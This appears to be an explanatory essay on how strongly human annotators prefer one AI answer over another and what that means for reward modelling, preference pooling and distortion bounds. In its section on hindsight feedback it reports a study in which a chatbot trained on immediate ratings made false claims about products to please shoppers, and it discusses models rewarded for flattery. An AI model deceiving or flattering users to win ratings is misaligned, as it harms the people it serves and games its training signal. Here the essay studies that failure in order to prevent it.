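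The 136 pairs came from 683 pairs of ratings of similar prompts, which suggests that about 20% were inconsistent. But the researchers excluded 71 of the 136 when they required identical prompts and answers, and in those 71 cases the person may have had a good reason to change the score. The classifications also depend on the researchers' judgment of which subjects a person could plausibly have a preference about.

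Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it, so an extreme rating doesn't guarantee a stable opinion.

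Ghafouri and colleagues largely accept one strong reply to these doubts, which is that annotators' judgments probably do rest on stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. For example, a cook is unlikely to change her mind about a recipe that ruins the batter. They also note that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract question about values, and most of their evidence comes from scores for single items. They are mainly concerned with harder subjects, such as political neutrality or emotional support. If annotators mostly use "much better" for clear differences in quality, strong labels should be among the most reliable, as the repeat test weakly suggests. This reasoning doesn't apply to an annotator who reacts strongly to a political answer because of something she read that morning.

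Repeating the questions also can't show whether annotators mean the same thing by their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same ratings if asked again. The same problem arises if one annotator always uses "much better" to mean that a response is far more valuable and another always uses it to mean that they are sure of their choice.

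### Why choices can't separate value from noise

The confusion between strength and confidence also appears in the mathematics of choice. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's judgments are equally noisy for every prompt. A heteroskedastic version, meaning one in which the amount of noise varies, gives each prompt its own noise level:

chance of choosing A over B = σ((value of A − value of B) / noise)

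Suppose the better of two medical answers is worth 6 more than the other, and the noise is 3 because annotators find the subject difficult. The better of two limericks is worth 2 more, and the noise is 1. The ratio of value difference to noise is 2 in both cases, so people choose the better option 88% of the time. Multiplying the difference and the noise by the same number doesn't change this probability, so we can't learn from repeated choices, however many we collect, that the medical difference is three times as large.

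In Wu's experiments, reversing labels at random shrank the reward gaps, even though it only added noise and didn't change what anyone values. In the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a similar drop. If people prefer an answer 88% of the time and 16% of the labels are then reversed, the labels favor that answer only 76% of the time, and the gap falls from 2 to about 1.1. A developer who saw only the smaller gap might wrongly conclude that people cared less.

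Reports of strength might supply the missing information. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser investigate this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which introduces a training method that uses both a margin and an estimated noise level for each prompt. In one version, each comparison has the score

score = (reward gap − margin) / noise

The scores and margins for a prompt are sometimes enough to work out the noise and the reward gaps. A single comparison of two different answers is never enough, because a larger noise level can always be offset by a different gap. Comparing the same pair twice can be enough if the two margins differ, since the gap is the same both times. Comparisons among three answers can also be enough, because they add a constraint: the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

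For example, suppose the gaps are 3 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 5 for A over C, and the noise is 2. The table shows what someone could infer under two sets of margins.

| Margins (A over B, B over C, A over C) | Scores | What fits the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 | Noise of 2 with gaps of 3, 2 and 5; noise of 4 with gaps of 5, 3 and 8; and many others |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 2 | Only noise of 2 with gaps of 3, 2 and 5 |

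In the second row, adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the reward gaps and leaves −1/noise. This equals −0.5, so the noise is 2. In the first row, the margins cancel too, so the result is zero whatever the noise.

The theorem states in general that the scores determine the noise and the gaps if and only if no set of numbers, one for each answer, has differences equal to the margins. Such a set exists in the first row (2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C) but not in the second.

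This condition limits how far the theorem supports the measurement claim. If reported strengths were exactly proportional to differences in value, they would always add up, as in the first row, and the condition would fail. It can hold only when the margins are inconsistent, for instance because a coarse scale turns all three preferences into "slightly better", or because one pair gets two different ratings. The theorem also assumes that the margins are already known in the same units as the rewards, so it cannot be used to check whether "slightly better" is really worth 1, which is the question a developer would most like to answer.

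Its conditions are also rarely met in practice. Khorasani and colleagues checked the two NVIDIA datasets they trained on, excluding records that compared an answer with itself. None of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 met the condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 did, 11 of them because the same pair appeared more than once with conflicting ratings. Almost every prompt had a single pair of answers with a single rating. Annotators also supply only choices and ratings, so the scores aren't observed. The researchers therefore estimate noise by pooling information across prompts, and they say their estimates may not match the true noise in people's judgments.

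### Can other annotators confirm a strong preference?

Khorasani and colleagues hid one HelpSteer3 annotator's judgment at a time and found that agreement was high even for slight preferences. The table groups the hidden judgments by how strongly the other annotators preferred their shared choice, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

| Average strength among the other annotators | Hidden judgments | Hidden annotator chose the same answer |
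|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The relation is clear, and a much larger set of training data showed it too. But the agreement is suspiciously high. None of 3,929 hidden annotators disagreed with a moderate or strong preference, although annotators elsewhere often disagree. This is partly because the test left out every case where the other annotators were divided. Filtering before the data's release may also have contributed. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's researchers used only the three most similar marks for each pair, and a similar step here would have removed the strongest disagreements from the released data.

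As Khorasani and colleagues note, we can't tell from the difference of 3.65 percentage points whether a higher rating reflects a larger difference in value or the same difference judged with less noise. A developer can use the ratings to discount unreliable labels in either case, but needs to know which it is to weigh a safer medical answer against a funnier limerick, because annotators who are equally sure of both choices might call both "much better".

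## Can a strong preference be at odds with what a person intends?

Yes, a person can strongly prefer an answer that works against her purpose, and she can care very little about a fault that defeats it.

### What "intent" can mean

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an assistant to write a login page. Her instruction is to produce a working page with boxes for a name and a password. Her goal is to let customers into their accounts and keep everyone else out. If she knew more about how criminals attack websites, she might instead ask how to connect her shop to an established sign-in service. Each of these could be called her intent, and they lead to different answers.

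| Answer | Follows her instruction | Serves her goal | What she would want if informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive page with a flaw that lets strangers in | Yes | No | No |
| Plain page without the flaw | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Guide to connecting a sign-in service | No | Yes | Yes |

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, includes these distinctions in a longer list of what an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or moral values. Following instructions literally can go badly wrong, as it did for King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Following intentions avoids that problem, but Gabriel points out that intentions can also be misinformed, irrational or harmful. Informed preferences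 would correct some of these mistakes, though a malicious aim is still harmful when the person is well informed. Nobody can observe what the shop owner would want if she knew more, so someone also has to decide how to correct her current preferences.

The intent claim is about the goal, the second of the three meanings. Some alignment researchers ask only that a system try to do what its operator wants, and it can try even if it misunderstands her. Preference strength is a judgment of answers, so it can help us assess whether an answer serves the person, but it is little evidence of what the system was trying to do.

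"Preference" is just as ambiguous. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call it a thin concept because it ranks two options without giving a reason. It can mean that someone is disposed to choose an option, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. The shop owner might like the attractive page much more and still, on reflection, judge the plain one better. A rating of "much better" doesn't show which of these she was reporting.

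Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that AI researchers use "reward" for preferences, goals, intents and desires alike, and cite Ouyang and colleagues' treatment of intent as an example. They suggest that a logical specification may suit goals better. For the shop owner, that could be the condition that nobody gets in without the right password. A page either meets that condition or fails it, whereas a scale of preference strength treats the failure as differing only in degree from an ugly font.

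On their account, judging whether an answer is helpful means estimating what the person is trying to achieve, then judging whether the answer helps her achieve it. Annotators can get either step wrong. They may not know what the shop owner wants, or they may know but fail to see that the page doesn't provide it.

### Deciding is different from wanting

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives a further reason to distinguish intent from preference strength by arguing that an intention is a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. People sometimes form an intention by settling on one of several equally attractive options, and the resulting plan guides what they do next. A traveller who likes Lisbon and Porto equally, and has booked Lisbon, firmly intends to go there without preferring it to Porto. She needs answers about Lisbon, however appealing answers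 about Porto may be.

Intentions also have to be consistent with one another in a way that desires don't. In Bratman's example, he can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. Preference data are like desires in this respect. The traveller may strongly and sincerely prefer an itinerary with an extra day trip in one comparison and an itinerary with more free time in another, but she doesn't have to reconcile these preferences in one plan for a two-day visit.

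What people try to do is also an unreliable guide to what they intend. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are difficult, and he knows they are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible because it raises his chance of hitting one. If trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, he would have two intentions that he knows can't both succeed, which would be irrational. But he is being reasonable, so he must be trying for at least one target without intending to hit it. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant for help with two job applications may be working hard on both without having decided to take either job.

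A person can have an overwhelming desire to do something without intending to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman's later work holds that a person's predominant desire need not commit her to acting on it, whereas an intention does. She keeps an intention without constantly reconsidering it, and she reasons from it about what to do next. Part of its value is that she can decide in advance how to act at times when she won't be thinking clearly.

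Strong preference and intent can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake about the facts. Suppose a student has decided to learn integration by doing the exercises herself. Late at night she asks an assistant for help, and it offers a hint and a full solution. She rates the full solution "much better" than the hint, and means it. Her preference for the solution is strongest just when her decision was meant to keep her working. Margin-aware training on many such ratings would make an assistant more likely to give full solutions.

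She may also have changed her mind, in which case an assistant that holds her to the old plan is just annoying. Philosophers still disagree about how readily people should reconsider their intentions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We can't tell from the rating alone whether she has dropped her plan or is failing to keep it.

Many pairs raise no conflict because the person's plan doesn't cover them. On Bratman's view, plans are usually partial, and people fill in the details later. The decision to visit Lisbon doesn't determine whether the itinerary should be a list or a paragraph. For a pair like that, her preference may be the best guide, and its strength shows how much the format matters to her.

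*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) argues that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, rather than a separate state of mind. This brings intent closer to preference, but a strong preference can still conflict with what a person intends. On this view, the shop owner's intention might consist of a desire to keep strangers out and a belief that a certain page will do that. If the belief is false, her desire for security can make her strongly prefer the page that lets strangers in.

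### Why strong preferences might still track intent

The case for the intent claim is that people should react more strongly to an answer that fails its purpose than to one that isn't to their taste. A failed answer can waste someone's afternoon or ruin a meal, while a clumsy sentence wastes a few seconds. If people do react this way, preference strength contains information about purpose that a plain choice leaves out.

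Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are generally critical of aligning AI with preferences, accept that a single reward can represent people's judgment reasonably well in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. In these settings, people often know how to weigh one consideration against another, for instance correctness against length. They doubt that a single reward would still represent people's judgment well across all the settings in which they use a general assistant.

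The two willingness-to-pay examples, the spreadsheet error and the "nuclear family" answers, fit this pattern. Whitfill and Slocum drew these pairs at random from the high and low ends of their data rather than picking them to make the point, but one pair from each end is too few to show how often a high amount marks a failure of purpose. They also found that training on the amounts helped on pairs that differed in substance and hurt on pairs that differed in style, though an AI model classified the pairs.

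A hypothetical example illustrates how much preference strength could help. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 pairs one answer fails its purpose, and that the answers in the other 80 differ only in matters of taste. Annotators mark one answer "much better" in 70% of the pairs with a failure and 10% of the others. That makes 14 pairs with a failure and 8 without, so 64% of the strong preferences involve a failure, compared with 20% of all pairs. If a strong preference has a weight of 3 and a slight one a weight of 1, the failures' share of the total weight rises from 20% to 33%.

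This benefit depends on two conditions. Annotators must notice when an answer fails, and few other things may provoke an equally strong reaction.

### Strong preferences for reasons that have nothing to do with the goal

Flattery can provoke such a reaction. The student who asked whether her essay was ready to hand in enjoyed the praise, but her enjoyment had no bearing on her mark. Confidence can have a similar effect. Suppose a traveller asks whether she may take her prescription medicine into another country. She gets one cheerful answer that she needs no paperwork, and another that the rules depend on the dose and she should ask the embassy. She may much prefer the first because it ends her worry, although she wants to arrive with her medicine.

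Whitfill and Slocum cite four studies from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that preference-based measures often reward longer answers, better style or flattery, sometimes even when the answers contain factual errors. They propose collecting data on preference strength so that training can put less weight on polish. This should work if annotators care only slightly about polish, but it is less promising for flattery, because people can care a great deal about praise for their own work.

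In the invented data, if praise and confident wording led annotators to mark 40% of the matters of taste "much better" instead of 10%, there would be 32 strong preferences about taste and still only 14 about failures. Failures would make up 30% of the strong preferences instead of 64%, and 25% of the total weight instead of 33%. If annotators marked 70% of the matters of taste "much better", a strong rating would give no information about whether an answer had failed.

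Even when people judge answers to their own questions, it can be hard to tell why they strongly prefer one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers that used personal information about them with answers that didn't, and 821 of their judgments passed quality checks. When the researchers told the chatbot to use personal details wherever possible, people preferred the impersonal answer 49.3% of the time and the personalised one 34.6% of the time; the rest were ties. Some preferences for the impersonal answer were strong.

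The strong ratings would support the intent claim if they reflected answers that missed what the person wanted. For example, someone who asks for a general overview of a topic may get an answer narrowed to her profession. But personal details can also feel intrusive in an answer that gives her what she asked for. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and they could have given the same rating for either reason. The study didn't test which answers were correct or more useful, so we can't tell from the strong ratings how often each reason applied.

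AI judges were poor at identifying these preferences. On 291 pairs with a clear preference, a language model acting as a judge picked the user's favourite 59.6% of the time, although it could see the same personal information. Ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. The judges also favoured personalised answers much more often than the users did. This matters for methods that take preference strength from AI judges, because the judges may be wrong about which answer the user prefers, regardless of whether that preference matches her intent.

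Annotators can also pursue the wrong goal because of how they read their instructions. Repeating the questions won't expose this, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing how groups of annotators respond to the same items, or investigating how people interpret the criteria.

### Serious faults that draw weak preferences

The shop owner's login page shows the opposite problem, where the annotator barely reacts to a difference that matters to the owner's goal. Suppose the attractive page inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a command to the shop's database. An attacker can then log in without a password by typing part of a command instead of a name. The plain page treats everything a visitor types as ordinary text, so this attack fails.

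An annotator who can't read code tries both pages with a correct password and a wrong one, and both behave as they should. He marks the attractive page "slightly better". The label is sincere, and he would give it again next week. Asking him how much he would pay doesn't help, because he would pay only for the difference he can see. Asking three more annotators with the same training doesn't help either, because they would probably agree with him.

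To see how this affects training, suppose annotators can't see half of the 20 failures in the invented data, and mark those pairs "much better" 10% of the time, as they do with matters of taste. Strong preferences again have three times the weight of slight ones.

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that annotators can see | 10% | 18% |
| Failure that annotators can't see | 10% | 9% |
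| Matter of taste | 80% | 73% |

Using preference strength in training nearly doubles the weight on visible failures and slightly reduces the weight on hidden ones. This may be a good trade-off, because the labels on the hidden failures depend on taste. About half of them may therefore favour the faulty answer, so giving them less weight does no harm.

The trade-off gets worse if the faulty answers also look more impressive. Suppose annotators mark 40% of the hidden failures "much better", each time in favour of the faulty answer. The hidden-failure pairs then receive 13% of the weight, more than their 10% share of the data, so using preference strength amplifies these mistakes instead of helping to correct them. Whether margin-aware training helps in such cases depends largely on whether answers with hidden faults tend to look more appealing.

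People can also react weakly to something important because they have learned to expect little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists four ways in which the preferences people reveal can mislead: they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. The login page is an example of a misinformed preference. Adaptive preferences are those that people have adjusted to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with a life of misfortune may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others. A patient whose doctors have always brushed her off may no longer expect to have a choice, so she might rate a full account of her treatment options only "slightly better" than a one-line reply, even though the account could change which treatment she chooses.

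### Ratings before and after the outcome

One way to look for misinformed preferences is to have people rate an answer, show them the outcome of following it, and ask them to rate it again. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with shopping advice in *RLHS*. They argue that annotators who rate an answer immediately are rating a forecast of how useful it will be. The answer can influence that forecast, so training on the ratings rewards a model for making people too optimistic.

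Their way of scoring purchases shows why this matters for preference strength. If a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, buying one without it scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable one scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the highest score is 1.

Suppose no television in the shop has 8K. An honest chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing, and she scores 0. Another falsely tells her that the cheapest one has it. If she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects a score of

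0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

If she rates each answer on its own, she will rate the false one higher by the equivalent of 0.8. If she were only 60% sure, the difference would be 0.2. In both cases, the honest answer turns out to be better by a full point once the television arrives. She prefers a falsehood more strongly when it is more convincing, although the damage is the same. A method that trains harder on strong preferences would therefore reinforce the most convincing falsehoods most. If she saw both answers side by side, she might notice the contradiction and become suspicious, which would weaken the effect.

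Liang and colleagues propose showing the annotator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. A second model predicts what the user would do and what would happen next, and the annotator uses this prediction to judge the conversation. The simulation can help even if it contains errors. As long as the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome, the chatbot isn't rewarded for making the annotator too hopeful.

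To test this, the researchers used DPO to train two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. A larger model acted as the annotator. For one version, it chose between conversations as soon as they ended, and for the other, it saw a simulated outcome before choosing. The researchers then recruited 200 people online to try the chatbots, dividing them between the two versions across ten shopping scenarios.

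Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with some features hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
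|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before participants learned the outcome, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback was ahead by 0.05 points. With about 100 people per chatbot, the standard error of that difference is about 0.14, so the two were effectively level. Afterwards, the other chatbot was ahead by 1.06 points, more than five standard errors. A developer who measured preference strength by subtracting the first ratings would have found a margin close to zero, and in the wrong direction, even though the difference between the chatbots mattered a great deal to participants once they knew about it.

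Liang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the first rating and the purchase score among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), so a high rating from these users did not reliably indicate that they had bought what they needed. The correlation was significant for the other chatbot. How well ratings reflect a person's goal can therefore depend on the model that wrote the answers as well as on the person rating them.

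This is good evidence that people can be immediately satisfied with an answer that doesn't serve their goal, but the experiment's setup made this easy. Only the chatbot could see the hidden features. The researchers assigned the requirements, and participants chose from set questions with prepared replies. One chatbot had also been trained on feedback that rewarded pleasing claims nobody could check. In the researchers' simulations of shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, such training raised users' satisfaction but reduced the benefit to them. The gap between satisfaction and benefit might be smaller for a model without that training.

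The experiment also didn't measure preference strength directly, because each participant rated a single conversation instead of comparing two answers and saying how much better one was. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recorded preference strength but didn't test correctness. Neither study breaks errors down by preference strength, so neither shows whether answers people call "much better" are correct more often than those they call "slightly better".

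Liang and colleagues also ran their models on TrustLLM, a benchmark that includes a test of flattery on which lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight scored 0.667. The direction of the differences fits their argument, even though the training covered only shopping, but the differences are small.

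Hindsight ratings come closer to what a person would want if informed, but they can penalize good advice that turns out badly. When a forecaster correctly gives a 20% chance of rain, it still rains one time in five, and the people who get wet may rate the forecast very harshly. Averaging over many simulated outcomes would remove this element of luck, which a single rating can't do, however strong it is.

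A simulation can also miss outcomes that occur much later or depend on information it doesn't include. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. The shop owner's login page might work for two years before anyone attacks it. If the simulating model also fails to detect the flaw, it will predict two years of satisfied customers, and the annotator will prefer the attractive page even more strongly than before.

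## What happens when the strengths of many people are pooled?

When a developer pools preference strengths from many people, those who report stronger preferences get more influence over the model. If people report only which option they prefer, everyone gets one vote per pair. Adding strengths can protect a minority with a lot at stake, but it can also give more influence to people who use the top of the scale freely.

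### Three mild preferences against one strong one

Suppose four people compare two versions of a cake recipe. Version Y includes a paragraph on nut allergies, and version X leaves it out. Three people find the paragraph tedious and prefer X with a strength of 1. The fourth has a nut allergy and prefers Y with a strength of 5. The table shows the reward gap at which each loss settles, with positive numbers favouring X.

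| Loss | Best gap of X over Y |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | log(3/1) = 1.10 |
| Weight | log(3/5) = −0.51 |
| Squared error | (1 + 1 + 1 − 5)/4 = −0.50 |
| Soft target, γ = 1 | 0.20 |
| Margin | 1.70 |

Plain DPO counts each person's label equally, so it favours X by three to one. The weight and squared error favour Y, because the fourth person's strength of 5 is more than the other three combined. The soft target and the margin limit the influence of any one label, so both favour X however strongly the fourth person prefers Y.

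Y looks right here, since three people lose a few seconds and one avoids a dangerous reaction. If the four were instead comparing summaries of a football match, and the fourth was a fan who couldn't bear to read that his team played badly, X would look right even though the labels were the same. X would also look right if the fourth person marked every preference as a 5. The developer can't tell from the labels for this pair which of these cases applies.

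### Is one person's "much better" as big as another's?

Preference strength has no natural unit. If Alice multiplied all her strengths by ten, the new numbers would describe her own trade-offs as well as the old ones did, but she would have ten times the influence when a developer averaged her numbers with Bob's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* makes the same point about utilities, which on their own give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as big as Bob's for beer over vodka. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), any general and valid way of combining such preferences needs a common unit.

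In the study by Peng and colleagues, the designer who used the extreme ratings most often chose them for 93.67% of pairs, and the one who used them least chose them for 0.17%. If a developer gave "better" a weight of 1 and "much better" a weight of 3, the first designer would have 2.9 times as much influence as the second. Some of the difference in their ratings may be real, because one designer may care more than another about how screens look, but the ratings can't show how much of it is.

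Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. However, the theorem they cite to justify this covers only rescaling a single preference. Dividing each person's amounts by a different number preserves the trade-offs within each person's answers but changes the trade-offs between people.

The rescaling works if people differ only in how freely they name large sums. But it assumes that each person's stakes vary equally widely, so it erases a real difference if Bob relies on the assistant to help manage his diabetes and Alice uses it to choose films.

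It also penalises people who care a lot about a few things. Suppose Alice values every improvement at $2. Carol, who has a nut allergy, also values improvements at $2 in 90% of pairs, but in the other 10%, which involve food safety, she values them at $20. If each person's signed amounts average zero, Alice's standard deviation is 2 and Carol's is 6.6.

| Preference | Stated amount | Rescaled strength |
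|---|---|---|
| Alice, every pair | $2 | 1.0 |
| Carol, ordinary pairs | $2 | 0.3 |
| Carol, food safety | $20 | 3.0 |

Carol's preferences on food safety were ten times as strong as Alice's and are now only three times as strong. On everything else they named the same amounts, but Carol's now count less than a third as much as Alice's.

Whitfill and Slocum take the smooth, single-peaked distribution of the rescaled amounts as a sign that poor normalisation was not a problem. But rescaling gives every annotator's amounts the same spread by construction, so the pooled distribution could look just as smooth if one annotator's real stakes were ten times another's.

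A better defence of the method is based on fairness. *Statistical normalization methods* argues that equalising variance is the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) similarly compares normalising utilities to giving each voter one vote, and warns that without normalisation the outcome favours whoever has the most magnified utilities. A developer can accept this argument without believing that everyone has equal stakes, but then the rescaled numbers no longer measure who would gain or lose most.

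Whitfill and Slocum avoid the wider problem by modeling only the developer's preference, which makes differences between annotators' spreads a measurement error they can remove. If annotators are standing in for users with their own needs, those differences may be information the developer should keep.

### What binary labels do with disagreement

Training without strengths still has this problem, because it has to combine the choices of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the reasons for disagreement are missing from the data. They call these reasons hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model.

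In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it adds an average of 1.2 units per student, but binary training favours leaving it out by a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

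Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, ordinary reward models rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%, and the reward model will score B higher. The comparisons with C give a crude measure of preference strength, because they show that the minority puts two answers above A. Without them, A would have won. Many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt, and for a single pair the Borda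 count follows the majority.

An answer's Borda count is equivalent to its percentile in each person's own ranking, averaged across people. If someone prefers an answer to 99% of the alternatives, it scores about 0.99 from her, whether it is only slightly better than the rest or could pay for her degree. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this tends to underweight extreme values. They think this is harmful in the Pell Grant case, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

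Binary training still ranks answers by their average value if people's deviations from that average follow the same well-behaved random pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about, say, an essay deadline. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Fitting people's numerical values by squared error does recover the averages, provided the numbers are on a common scale.

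Hidden context can also come from the instructions annotators receive. In Anthropic's preference data, some annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that range. This cut the 25.1% figure to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method penalises answers that people are likely to disagree about, and it doesn't require data on why they disagree.

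### How much can choices alone lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) quantifies the possible loss. It assumes that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own values multiplied by a constant β (unrelated to the β in DPO). The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the method's model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the value they could have had.

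If each user makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers.

| β | Chance of choosing a worthless answer over a perfect one | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 |

To prove the bound, Gölz and colleagues construct a small minority with a strong preference and a large majority with a weak one. Suppose β is 4.6 and 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority chooses the special answer over any other 99% of the time, which is 49 percentage points above chance. The majority chooses the other answer 51.15% of the time, only 1.15 points above chance. At these group sizes the two effects cancel,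 so every answer beats every other half the time.

The special answer has an average value of 0.0229, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of each other answer, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's but shifts choices only about 43 times as much, because the logistic curve flattens out. The bound is the ratio of 100 to about 43.

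Binary data shows preference strength only through hesitation, so the guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time, achieves the best possible guarantee. The distortion of RLHF and DPO can be about twice as high as that of Nash learning when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β if the model has to stay close to its reference model, as it usually does.

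These are worst cases, and the loss on a typical dataset may be much smaller. The definition also assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's, so the bound on what is lost by using comparisons applies only if values can be compared between people.

### Would reported strengths help?

Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a little extra information could beat their bound. Research on voting suggests that it can help a great deal, though in a different model. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) treats voters and candidates as points in space and judges a winner by its total distance from the voters, where less is better. With two candidates, a rule that uses only votes can choose one whose total distance is three times the lowest possible. If each voter also reports whether one candidate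 is at least 2.41 times as far away as the other, the worst case falls to 1.83 times.

Knowing the exact strengths lowers it only to 1.41, because each voter reports a ratio of distances. When two voters disagree about candidates P and Q, their ratios don't show whose distances are larger.

| Voter | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers P | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| Prefers Q | 1.71 | 0.71 | 2.41 |

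Both report the same strength, so a voting rule has no basis for favouring either candidate. But the total cost is 2.00 if P wins and 1.41 if Q wins.

The benefit also depends on everyone using the scale in the same way. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, let voters mark some preferences as strong. The worst case can fall below 3 if voters must mark every preference that passes a fixed threshold, but it stays at 3 if marking is optional, because voters might mark nothing. In training data, a missing "much better" may likewise reflect either a weak preference or a cautious annotator, such as the designer who almost never chose an extreme rating.

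*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) finds that asking for a limited number of numerical values can greatly outperform any rule that uses only rankings. A developer might therefore ask for preference strengths on a few well-chosen pairs instead of every pair, though the values would still need a common scale.

Another option is to record the hidden context. A chatbot that knows a student's income can mention the Pell Grant to those who might qualify, without having to trade their benefit against other students' boredom. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns from one comparison per user but can give different groups different answers. They tested it with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate choices and then to score the results. For the worst-served group, average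 distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which treats everyone alike. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning was worse for that group than no training. The method helps only if the recorded groups predict what people want.

### When exaggeration pays

If stronger preferences count for more, people who care about the outcome have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the fourth person in the cake example prefers Y with a true strength of 2. Honest reports give X a total weight of 3 and Y a weight of 2, so X wins. By reporting 5, the fourth person makes Y win. If the other three notice and also report 5, the totals become 15 and 5, and the best gap returns to log 3, or 1.10. Once everyone exaggerates, the reported strengths add no information beyond which option each person chose.

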